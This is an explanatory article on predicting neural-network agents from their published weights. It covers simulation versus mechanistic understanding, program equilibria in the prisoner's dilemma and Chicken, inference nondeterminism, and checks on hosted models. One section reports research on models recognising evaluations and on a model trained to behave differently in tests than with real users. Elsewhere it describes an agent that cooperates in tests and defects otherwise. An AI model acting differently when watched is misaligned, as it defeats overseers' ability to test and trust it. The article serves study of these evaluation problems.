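# Predicting a neural agent by running its weights or by understanding them

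## What it means to predict an agent from its weights

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its situation and chooses actions, usually on behalf of a person or a firm. Many agents now run on a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that are set by training. Anyone who deals with an agent, whether as a customer, a competitor, a regulator or another agent, has reason to predict what it will do. If the developer publishes the weights, they can run a copy of the agent on the situations that matter and observe what it does. They can also study the weights until they understand how the weights produce the agent's behaviour, and use that understanding to predict what it will do.

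### Weights and the forward pass

The *Glossary* of NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes a network's weights as numerical parameters that help determine its output in response to inputs. The output also depends on the network's architecture, the fixed plan of which numbers it multiplies and adds, and in what order. Computing an output from an input once is called a forward pass.

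A very small network shows what happens in one. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and four weights: 1, −1, −1 and 1. It computes two sums, 1·*a* − 1·*b* and −1·*a* + 1·*b*, and replaces any negative result with zero. On the input (7, 4) the sums are 3 and −3, so the output is (3, 0). Larger networks repeat these steps in layers. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, write a plain layered network as a single formula, which with two hidden layers reads

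M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)).

Here x is the list of input numbers, each W is a table of weights, and φ is the activation function, a simple operation applied between the multiplications, such as replacing negatives with zero. A language model has a more elaborate architecture and often tens of billions of weights, but it is also a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. Each forward pass produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, so a 200-token answer takes about 200 passes.

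*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) takes from John von Neumann the point that a computer program is both a set of instructions for a machine and a file that other programs can read and compare. The same is true of a neural network's weights. Someone who downloads them can run the network, given the right hardware, and also has a complete description of it, because the weights and the architecture determine its response to any input.

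A network's weights can describe it completely without being readable. A human programmer usually had a reason for each line of a program, and a reader can often work it out, but nobody chose the individual weights of a trained network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, and that nobody yet understands how trained networks work. Reading weights can also be studied separately from running them. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a test in which a language model receives another network's weights as text and cannot run that network, a task closer to reading a program than to watching a computation.

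A firm that can only query a hosted model sees its outputs, one at a time and on the owner's terms. If the weights are published, the firm can run the model in private, as often as its hardware allows, and inspect every intermediate number. This kind of access is available for strong, recent models too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced models with downloadable weights only several months behind the best proprietary ones.

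### A mediator for two firms

Suppose two haulage firms, A and B, share a loading dock that takes one lorry at a time. Each firm has an AI agent, and every morning both agents report to a mediator, a third party that privately recommends an action to each. Each report is ten whole numbers from 0 to 99, for things such as lorries waiting, pallets of fresh food and hours to the next deadline. The mediator feeds both reports through a neural network and sends each agent one word, "go" or "wait". Neither agent sees the other's report or recommendation. The network's weights are public.

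Each agent may ignore the advice, and whether it should depends on what the mediator sent to the other firm. Two lorries arriving at once block the dock, and if both firms wait, the slot is wasted. So A's agent wants to predict the mediator, which makes the mediator its counterpart, meaning the agent whose behaviour someone else wants to predict.

Some researchers use "mediator" for a device that can make a player's move. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language-model agents, players can delegate their moves to such a mediator. In one of its tasks, the mediators that players propose follow a two-line rule, which gives one action if a single player delegates and another if both do. Anyone who reads the rule can predict the mediator in every case. The dock mediator only recommends moves, and if it follows a rule that simple, the rule is somewhere in its weights.

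### Three questions

A's agent might ask three kinds of question about the mediator. The first is what it will do on a particular input, such as what it will recommend on one pair of reports. The second is how often it will do something over a range of inputs, such as how often it will send A "wait" over a year of ordinary mornings. The third is whether it will ever do something, such as send "go" to both firms at once. People easily mistake one question for another, and this causes much confusion about what a test of an AI system has established.

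One can answer all of these questions for a small enough mediator by reading its weights. Suppose each firm reports its urgency as a single number, *a* for A and *b* for B, and the mediator is the network with four weights. A gets "go" if the first output is above zero and "wait" otherwise, and the same rule applies to B and the second output. If the reports are (7, 4), the output is (3, 0), so A goes to the dock and B waits. Both firms get "wait" only when *a* equals *b*. If the two numbers are independent and each is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 99, the probability of this on a given morning is exactly 1 in 100. The firms never both get "go", because *a* would have to be greater than *b* and *b* greater than *a*.

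With the full mediator nobody can see this at a glance, and the obvious thing to do is to run it.

Running a copy of the mediator once on the two reports is enough to predict its recommendations, because the copy does the same arithmetic as the original. This holds if the mediator makes no random choices, or if the copy can repeat them. A's agent knows its own report but has to guess B's, so its only uncertainty is about the input.

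To answer "how often", the agent must first specify a range of inputs, D, such as the pairs of reports that a normal year produces. It then draws pairs from D at random, runs the mediator on each, and counts how often the answer occurs. This sampling gives an approximate answer, with a typical error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. If the true rate of "wait" is 10 per cent, 10,000 runs will usually give an estimate within about 0.3 percentage points of it, and reducing that error to a tenth takes a million runs. Wu and colleagues state the rule for their own networks as 1/ε² runs for a mean squared error on the order of ε². The estimate applies only to D. During a port strike the reports look different, so last year's rate may not hold.

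A single run that sends "go" to both firms is enough to answer the "will it ever" question with a yes, but answering no by running the mediator would require trying every pair of reports. Each firm has 10²⁰ possible reports, which makes 10⁴⁰ pairs. At a billion runs per second, trying them all would take about 3 × 10²³ years, more than ten trillion times the age of the universe. Testing only a sample does not help much. Suppose that the mediator sends both firms "go" on one pair in a trillion. A million random runs would have about one chance in a million of hitting such a pair, although 10²⁸ of them exist and a firm that stood to gain from a blocked dock might look for one. Barez and colleagues make the same point about behavioural tests in general, which can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent.

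### Two routes, and the range between them

Simulation means running a copy of the counterpart on a chosen input and observing what it does. This requires hardware but no understanding of how the counterpart works. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) count this as a practical advantage, because a program that simulates can deal with an opponent as opaque as a large neural network, even though it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the network's output.

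Mechanistic understanding, the other route, is knowledge of how the weights produce behaviour, good enough to predict behaviour that nobody has observed. The definition requires prediction because a plausible story about a network's insides is easy to invent. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Not everyone assumes that a person has to understand the explanation. *Competing with sampling* (2025), an essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, envisions an explanation written in a formal language. It could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, and an algorithm would read it and derive the predictions.

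ARC also gives an example of how the reasoning differs between the two routes. Suppose a network takes inputs of *n* bits, so there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and it outputs 1 on each of the hundred that someone tries. Sampling gives an estimate of 1 for the average output over all inputs, on the assumption that the hundred are representative. A second estimator may use only what it can deduce, and its explanation of the network suggests an average of 0 and nothing more. Its estimate is 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0 for any sizeable *n*, because it counts the hundred checked outputs but has no basis for extending them to the other inputs. If the network really does output 1 everywhere, this estimator needs an explanation of why before it can answer 1. A mechanistic estimate is a number deduced in this way from a network's structure.

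Insisting on deduction is stubborn when estimating everyday rates, because random draws are representative with high probability, so sampling works well. Deduction is useful when it matters what share of inputs a conclusion rests on, which we can call the method's coverage. A hundred runs by themselves cover a hundred inputs, whereas the fact that *a* cannot be greater than *b* while *b* is greater than *a* covers every input the little mediator could receive.

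Still, running the weights and understanding them are better thought of as the ends of a range than as opposites. A run is itself a step-by-step derivation of the output from the weights and one input. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that a successful simulation is a concrete computational proof of what a program does. That proof is complete, but it covers only one case. Running the network on every input would cover every case, but the combined derivations would usually be absurdly long. An explanation is a shorter derivation that covers many cases together.

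*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches on networks small enough to run on every possible input. The researchers trained 151 tiny transformers (the architecture behind language models) to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running the networks on all 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, inputs took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave their exact accuracy, 99.92 per cent on average. The researchers then found that the networks attend far more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to, while the order of the numbers hardly matters. Using part of this explanation, they needed to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers. The resulting proof took about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.31 per cent. A shorter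 proof, at about 2²¹ operations, guaranteed only 70.2 per cent for the same networks. The gap between 70.2 and 99.92 per cent reflects what the explanation left out, because a proof must use the worst case for any part of the network that it does not account for.

### Games between programs

The dock mediator has no stake in the outcome and doesn't try to predict the firms. The situation is different when the counterpart is also a player. The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. In Tennenholtz's version, two programmers decide whether to open their disk space to public use. The same game applies to the firms if each has a warehouse that it can share with the other (cooperate) or close (defect). In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

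| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Any four numbers ranked in the same order would do. A does better by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Both firms would still prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 3 instead of 1.

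This reasoning takes for granted that neither firm's choice can depend on the other's. A program game drops that assumption. Each player submits a program, each program receives the other players' programs as input, and each outputs an action. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) writes player *i*'s payoff as

uᵢ(prog₁(prog₂), prog₂(prog₁)),

which is to say: run each program on the text of the other, then look up the two resulting actions in the table. The idea is older than the name, and Cooper and colleagues cite a version by McAfee from 1984. "Program" can also mean a good deal more than code. Duclaux and colleagues include model weights, company bylaws and constitutions, as long as each side can examine the inner workings of the other's. Two firms that publish the weights of their own agents, and not just of the mediator between them, are playing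 a game of roughly this kind.

A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs such that no player gains by replacing its own. Tennenholtz points out that this is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. Suppose A submits a program that runs B's program and copies its action, and B submits one that always cooperates. Both programs cooperate, so each firm gets 3. This is not a program equilibrium, because A could have got 5 by submitting a program that always defects.

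Tennenholtz grants that the computer running the submitted programs can be seen as a kind of mediator. But with a mediator, the firms at the dock send reports to a third party and receive advice, whereas in a program game one player's program predicts what another's will do by comparing its text, running it or proving something about it. If both firms submit the copying program, however, each starts by running the other, which starts by running the first, and neither ever outputs an action. Definitions of the program game therefore either allow only programs that halt against each other or assign a default action, such as defection, to those that do not.

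## Running a copy of the agent on expected inputs

To predict an agent by simulation, one loads the weights, rebuilds the rest of the agent around them, constructs the input it will probably receive, and runs the copy. If the output involves chance, one runs the copy many times and counts how often each output occurs. Loading the weights is usually easy, since developers publish them as files together with code for the architecture, and most failures come from the other steps.

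### Rebuilding the rest of the agent

The four-weight dock network consists almost entirely of its weights. The dock's operator could replace it with a language model that reads both firms' reports as text, writes a few hundred tokens of reasoning and then sends each firm "go" or "wait". The model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every input, might include the line "fresh food goes first". A copy run without that line might favour whichever lorry has waited longest. Its predictions would be right on most mornings but wrong whenever the fresh food is in the lorry that arrived last.

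A copy can also mispredict the agent if it lacks the agent's tools or memory. If the mediator looks up the traffic before it decides, a copy without the traffic feed continues from a different text. If the mediator keeps notes from earlier days, a note that B jumped the queue on Monday may lead it to deny B the slot on Tuesday, and a copy with an empty memory lacks the information to predict that.

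The sampling settings control how the model's scores become words. At each step, the network gives every possible next token a score. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method in which the software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A setting called temperature multiplies the noise, so at temperature 0 there is none and the top-scoring token always wins. If the agent runs at temperature 1, a copy at temperature 0 therefore shows one of its likely answers but none of the others. A developer who releases the weights supplies only the architecture and the weights. *DiFR*'s full specification of a run also includes the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed, a number from which the software generates the noise.

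Someone who lacks one of these parts can still try several plausible versions of it. If the mediator recommends the same thing under ten different system prompts, the missing prompt probably doesn't matter much for that input.

### Guessing the other firm's report

Even with a perfect copy, A's agent has to guess B's half of the input, so it runs the copy on many possible reports from B. Once the recommendation to A arrives, A's agent can improve its prediction by discarding every run in which the copy sent A a different recommendation.

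The four-weight network is simple enough to do this by hand. Say A reports 70. If A receives "go", B's number must be below 70, so B received "wait". If A receives "wait", B's number is from 70 to 99, and B also received "wait" only if its number is exactly 70. If all numbers are equally likely, the chance of that is 1 in 30. But if B's agent reports only multiples of ten, the possibilities are 70, 80 and 90, and the chance is 1 in 3. So even with a perfect copy of the mediator, if A doesn't know about B's habit, its estimate is off by a factor of ten.

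### When an exact copy gives a different answer

On real hardware, a copy's arithmetic only approximately matches the original's. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme case. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

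Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the long sums differently for different batch sizes, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. If A runs its copy on an idle machine while the real mediator runs on a crowded server, the two can disagree even at temperature 0. People often attribute such differences to the parallel parts of a chip finishing in an unpredictable order. The essay argues that this isn't the cause when a language model answers a request, because a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will repeat its output to the last digit.

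To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common occurred 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The company then switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26.

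LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same remedy in SGLang, a program for serving language models. However, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the fixed order still depends on the chip's design, so A can't count on matching a mediator that runs on a different kind of chip.

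These rounding differences are tiny and change a token only when the two leading candidates are nearly tied. But *LLM-42* (2026) explains how they spread from layer to layer and token to token, and a long answer has many points where they can change a token. Yuan and colleagues (2025), as summarised in the study of chip architectures, ran models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of hardware and settings. Models that write out long reasoning diverged on almost every problem within about 100 tokens, and accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9 per cent.

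How much this matters depends on what one wants to predict. Queens is in New York City, so a copy that names one when the original names the other has still predicted the substance of the answer. For A's agent, only the last word matters, "go" or "wait", and it may stay the same even when the reasoning before it differs. The mathematics results are more worrying because the final answers changed too.

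### How small errors compound

An agent that books freight or writes software takes many steps, and each step affects what it sees next. If a copy agrees with the original on 99 per cent of steps, and the disagreements are independent, the chance that they agree on all *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ. This is about 90 per cent for 10 steps, 50 per cent for 69 steps and 37 per cent for 100. For a 90 per cent chance over 100 steps, the copy would have to agree with the original on about 99.9 per cent of steps.

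The independence assumption is crude. Qwen's answers agreed for 102 tokens and then split at one particular place, as one would expect if disagreements occur mainly at near-ties. Two runs can also diverge and still reach the same result, as when an agent compares two carriers in a different order but books the same one. So 37 per cent is the chance of an identical sequence of steps, and the chance of the same outcome may be much higher. However, one early disagreement can also send the copy somewhere the original never goes, which makes the same outcome less likely.

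The errors don't accumulate if one can watch the original and restart the copy from the original's position after every step. A's agent can do roughly this at the dock, where it predicts one recommendation each morning and learns its own the same day. A firm that wants to plan the whole quarter in advance has no observed positions from which to restart the copy.

### Predicting a distribution or a single draw

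When an agent randomises on purpose, predicting it can mean knowing the probability of each move or knowing which move it will make. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Bob sends a robot that picks each move with probability one third. Learning those probabilities doesn't help Alice, but if she can also predict the robot's random numbers, she wins every time. Bob could instead choose at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. Alice then wins by examining the robot he sent, because that robot always plays the same move.

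A language model usually picks its answer using random numbers that software generates from a seed. A copy run with the same seed gets the same random numbers, so it gives the same answer as the original unless rounding differences change it. With a different seed, the copy gives one sample from the distribution of possible answers, and many such samples show roughly how likely each answer is.

A mediator can be useful because nobody can predict its draw. The standard example is the game of Chicken. Suppose that in busy weeks each firm sends either half a load (yield) or a full load (dare) to the dock. Two half loads fit easily. A full load gets in ahead of a half load, which waits until evening, and two full loads block the dock. A's payoff again comes first.

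| | B yields | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a mediator, there is an equilibrium in which each firm yields with probability 2/3 and gets about 4.67 on average. The mediator can raise this average by picking one of the three outcomes other than mutual daring, each with probability 1/3, and privately telling each firm whether to yield or dare.

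If A receives "dare", it knows that B received "yield", so daring gives A 7 and yielding would give it 6. If A receives "yield", B is equally likely to have received either word. Obeying then gives A an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, while daring gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. So A obeys in both cases, and by symmetry so does B, which gives each firm 5 on average. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

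If A runs a copy of the mediator with the right seed, it knows when both firms have received "yield". A then dares, because 7 is more than 6. Its average rises to about 5.33 and B's falls to about 3.67. B can't gain by disobeying, because A dares whenever B receives "yield", and B prefers 2 to 0. If both firms can see the draw and each expects the other to obey, they both dare on the third of mornings when both receive "yield". They block the dock on those mornings and average 3 overall, which is worse than having no mediator.

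Publishing the mediator's weights does no harm here, since the firms are supposed to know the probabilities anyway. But the mediator still needs a secret random seed. A seed computed from the date or another public number gives no protection, and one computed from the firms' reports protects them only to the extent that neither firm can guess the other's report.

The firms' own agents can also keep their randomness secret. In the 2024 paper's model of this case, one player may pay a small fee to learn the exact probabilities with which the other's agent will act, but not which action it will draw, and then makes its best reply. The paper proves that every Nash equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium when simulation is allowed, because if the other player always submits the same agent, paying the fee reveals nothing that the equilibrium doesn't already assume. Simulation can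 therefore add better outcomes, but it can't rule out the bad ones that were already possible.

Kovařík and colleagues show that simulation never produces an equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated agent sees the other player's move before acting. Bob can keep making his robot slightly less cooperative until Alice barely gains from going along with it and can't recover her simulation fee. Simulation therefore brings no benefit in a basic trust game, although predicting the robot's actual move would have helped both players there.

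The result changes if Alice can partly trust the robot. Once the robot becomes too unreliable, she switches to the cautious option, which costs Bob money, so he has a reason to stop earlier. Under some conditions on the payoffs, both players then gain from simulation. They can also gain in games where they must first agree on what to do together and then trust each other to do it. But deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all games.

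Sometimes both players are better off if simulation can't reveal the result of a random draw. For example, Bob's robot might keep its profits behind a randomly generated password. If Alice can predict the robot exactly, she can predict the password and take the money, so Bob won't deal with her. If she can learn only the probabilities, the password is safe and they can cooperate. The mediator has the same kind of problem with its seed.

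All of these theorems assume that the simulating player learns the probabilities exactly. A real firm would estimate them from repeated runs, and Kovařík and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Whether the copy can tell that it is a copy

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, states another assumption, that the simulated AI either doesn't learn that it is in a simulation or can't react to this. Without this assumption, Bob could submit an agent that cooperates in tests and defects otherwise, and Alice's simulation would mislead her.

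A copy given the same input, seed and arithmetic as the original can't behave differently from it, however good it is at recognising tests. The prediction can go wrong when the constructed input differs from the real one. A invents a report for B with ten round numbers, leaves out the traffic feed and forgets to change the date, and B's copy could infer from any of these that no lorry is waiting. Replaying all the input from a real morning is much safer than inventing it.

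Researchers have measured how well language models notice such differences. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. They showed the records to 12 models and asked each up to five questions, such as whether the exchange came from a real need or from a test. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then computed each model's AUROC, the chance that a random test record scores higher than a random ordinary one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than that developer's older ones. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found values of up to 0.83 on 1,000 records, and up to 0.95 on the agent sessions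 among them.

These figures don't measure the chance that a copy of the mediator will recognize A's simulation. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. Many of the tests were also standard benchmarks, which look like exams. The models also picked up on some cues unrelated to testing. The identity of the model that wrote a record explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores for ordinary-use records.

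Models also mention being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model did this rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used simple classifiers to read the intermediate numbers of six models. The classifiers could tell test prompts from ordinary ones in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7.

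It is less clear how often recognising a test changes behaviour, and the evidence reviewed in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) is mixed. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models change their behaviour little when they say they are being tested. But Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests, so a developer with a motive could build such an agent. The review also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

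Hua and colleagues adjusted their model's activations and got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. Doing this requires access to the weights, not just the ability to query the agent. But it is no longer pure simulation, because one has to find out which activations to adjust.

### Checking that the deployed agent runs the released weights

A good copy of the published model is useless if the operator runs something else. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because large models are expensive to run and many users rent them from hosting companies. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that these services give no cryptographic proof that they run the model they name. A host can save money by quantizing the model (rounding its weights to fewer digits) or by substituting a smaller one. It can also make mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues report that the developer of Kimi K2 compared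 services offering the model and found that some matched the reference version by only 61 to 72 per cent on rough measures of tool use.

In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced Model Equality Testing, which collects answers from a service and from a trusted copy and tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. They found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models failed the test. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which cites this result, describes a method that repeats a harmless everyday question with a one-token answer and compares how often each answer appears. A dishonest host would find it hard to prepare for such questions without imitating the whole model.

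Comparing distributions still lets a dishonest host change some answers undetected, because many different answers fit the same distribution. Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, prevents most of this by having the host generate its answer with a known seed. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy, adds the same seeded noise to the scores at each position, and sees which token the copy would have picked. The difference is zero if the host's token matches, and otherwise it is how far the host's token scored below the copy's. The checker averages these differences over many tokens.

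With an honest host, over 98 per cent of tokens match exactly. The copy predicts each token from the host's actual text so far, so a mismatch at one token doesn't affect the rest. If the copy instead generated the whole answer independently, with a 98 per cent chance of matching at each token and independent errors, two runs of 200 tokens would be identical only about 2 per cent of the time. The method distinguished models with weights rounded to 4 bits from honest ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while subtler changes took thousands. It was less reliable when the honest hosts used different hardware and software. For one model, a standard software package produced differences as large as those from a deliberate reduction in precision, so a checker has to decide how much deviation still counts as the same model.

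At temperature 0 the checker doesn't need a seed, so anyone with the weights can test a host this way today. But a host could run the real model only for requests at temperature 0 and use one that needs less compute for everything else. Another of Karvonen and colleagues' methods compares compressed records of the network's intermediate numbers and detects 4-bit rounding within two tokens. It can't show that the model generated the text, because a host could write any answer and then run the real model over it. Cryptographic proofs of the whole computation would give the strongest guarantee, but one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights, or six days for a 200-token answer.

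At the dock, A can't replay the mediator's decision because it has neither B's report nor the secret seed, but the check can wait until the lorries have left. The operator can then give the seed, the system prompt and both reports to an auditor whom both firms trust, and the auditor can run the check. If the operator also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed each morning, it can't swap in a more convenient seed later. The auditor should also ask for the mediator's written reasoning. At two words a day, the decisions alone would take 150 mornings to reach 300 tokens, whereas a few hundred tokens of reasoning might expose a crude substitution on the first day.

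## When agents simulate each other

Simulation is harder when the counterpart also simulates. If the two firms' programs in the warehouse game, A and B, simulate each other, A's prediction of B requires B's prediction of A, which requires A's prediction of B, and so on without end. This is called the regress. The earliest way around it was to compare the text of the two programs instead of predicting what they would do.

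### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both firms submit it, both cooperate and each gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program defects, so A gets at most 1. Neither firm gains by changing its program, so this is a program equilibrium. The comparison always finishes, because neither program runs the other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* traces the idea to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

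The trick also works in games with more players and more actions. Suppose the players agree on a strategy for each of them, possibly a randomised one. For each player, they also work out how the others could punish it by keeping its payoff as low as possible, even if it made its best reply. That payoff is the player's threat point. Everyone submits the same program, which contains the agreed strategies and all the punishments. The program compares each of the other players' texts with its own in turn. If they all match, it plays its part in the agreement. Otherwise, it plays its part in punishing the first player whose text differs.

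Tennenholtz proves that such programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could produce with independent strategies, as long as each player gets at least its threat point. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. In the warehouse game, each firm's threat point is 1, since the other can always defect, so both mutual cooperation and lopsided deals are possible. In *49*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon University gives the example of one player cooperating 60 per cent of the time and the other always cooperating. With the warehouse payoffs, the first firm would average 3.8 and the second 1.8. The second firm can't do better, because any other program would get it at most 1.

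In the busy-week game, where each firm sends a half or a full load, the threat point is 2. With exact-copy programs, both firms could send half loads every week and get 6 each, more than the 5 they average with the mediator's help.

These programs cooperate only with programs whose text is identical to their own. Oesterheld points out that an extra space is enough to break cooperation. Writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect" also breaks it. Two firms that submit these versions both defect and get 1 each, although both meant to cooperate. Exact matches are even less likely between neural agents. If B rounds its copy of the weights to save memory, or adds a line to the system prompt, the files no longer match.

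Comparing texts more loosely can be worse. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for a particular word in the opponent's text. He thinks the winner contained the right words and defected anyway. A program that responds to its opponent's behavior rather than the wording of its text would avoid both problems.

### Why copying the other program never halts

The obvious candidate is the copying program, which runs the other program and repeats its action. It works well if only one side uses it. If A submits it and B knows this, B gets 3 by submitting a program that cooperates and only 1 by submitting one that defects.

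If both firms submit a program that simulates the other firm's program and copies its move, neither program ever halts, and both firms get a payoff of 1 if the rules count this as defection. A faster computer wouldn't help, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the copying rule, so the rule doesn't determine an answer.

The chain has to end at a point that can't be predicted from within any run. If it ended at a fixed depth, for example by making the tenth run cooperate outright, each run would need its depth as an input. A could then submit a program that uses this input to cooperate in every simulated run and defect in the outermost one, where its action counts.

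### A small chance of cooperating outright

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that, with a small probability ε, cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program on the first program's text and copies the result.

Suppose both firms submit this program with ε = 0.05. Each run has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating outright. Otherwise, A's program runs B's, or B's runs A's, which adds another run to the chain. When a run cooperates outright, the run that started it copies "cooperate", and so does each earlier run, back to A's original one. The probability that the chain is still going after *n* runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the programs halt with probability 1. They always cooperate, because "cooperate" is the only action that can enter the chain.

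Let N be the average number of runs in a chain, including the first. The first run always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it starts a new chain of the same average length, so N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, which gives N = 1/ε. At ε = 0.05, a chain averages 20 runs, and about one chain in 170 is longer than 100 runs. B's program starts a separate chain, so a game averages 40 runs.

Filan objects that most of this work is wasted, since the programs go back and forth until the coin ends the chain. Oesterheld agrees and suggests that a program could first check whether its opponent is the same kind of program. If it is, the program can draw the length of the chain at random without running anything, or just cooperate, since every chain ends in cooperation.

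Oesterheld compares the program with tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The program's outright cooperation corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to a later round. His paper turns other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way and proves that the programs inherit the strategies' properties.

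The program reacts only to behaviour, so formatting makes no difference. The two firms can also use different values of ε or write their programs differently. The 2022 note shows that the program even cooperates with programs that search for a proof that their opponent will cooperate.

### How large the chance of cooperation can be

A larger ε makes the chains shorter, but it also gives more away to a defector. If B submits Oesterheld's program and A submits one that always defects, B cooperates with probability ε, when its coin says so, and otherwise defects. A's average payoff is

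5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This is no more than the 3 that A gets from mutual cooperation if ε is at most 1/2.

However, A could do better by defecting only some of the time. Suppose A's program defects with probability *q*. B's program samples A's behaviour once, so it defects with probability (1 − ε)*q*, independently of what A's real run does. Multiplying out the four possible outcomes gives A an average of

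3 + (3ε − 1)q − (1 − ε)q².

When *q* is small, the last term is negligible, so A gains from occasional defection if 3ε − 1 is positive. Deterring every such program therefore requires ε to be at most 1/3. When defections are rare, each one gains A 2 points, because it gets 5 instead of 3. But for every real defection there are on average 1 − ε occasions when B's simulation shows A defecting and A's real run cooperates, and A loses 3 points each time. The threat works if 2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), or ε ≤ 1/3.

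At ε = 0.4, a program that defects against B one time in six gets about 3.017, while one that always defects gets only 2.6. The first program's gain is tiny, but it is enough to break the equilibrium. When ε is at most 1/3, no program A submits can gain by defecting, because any program has some overall probability of defecting against B's program, and B's simulation of it defects with the same probability.

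The 2022 note gives a higher limit, 2/3, because its prisoner's dilemma gives 4 points instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator. With those payoffs, a program that always defects gets 1 + 3ε, which is at most 3 if ε ≤ 2/3. A rare defection gains 1 point and loses an expected 3(1 − ε), so it brings no net gain if 1 ≤ 3(1 − ε), which also means ε ≤ 2/3. The two limits agree because defecting in that game gains 1 point whatever the other player does. In the warehouse game, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so a firm does best by defecting rarely enough that the other usually still cooperates.

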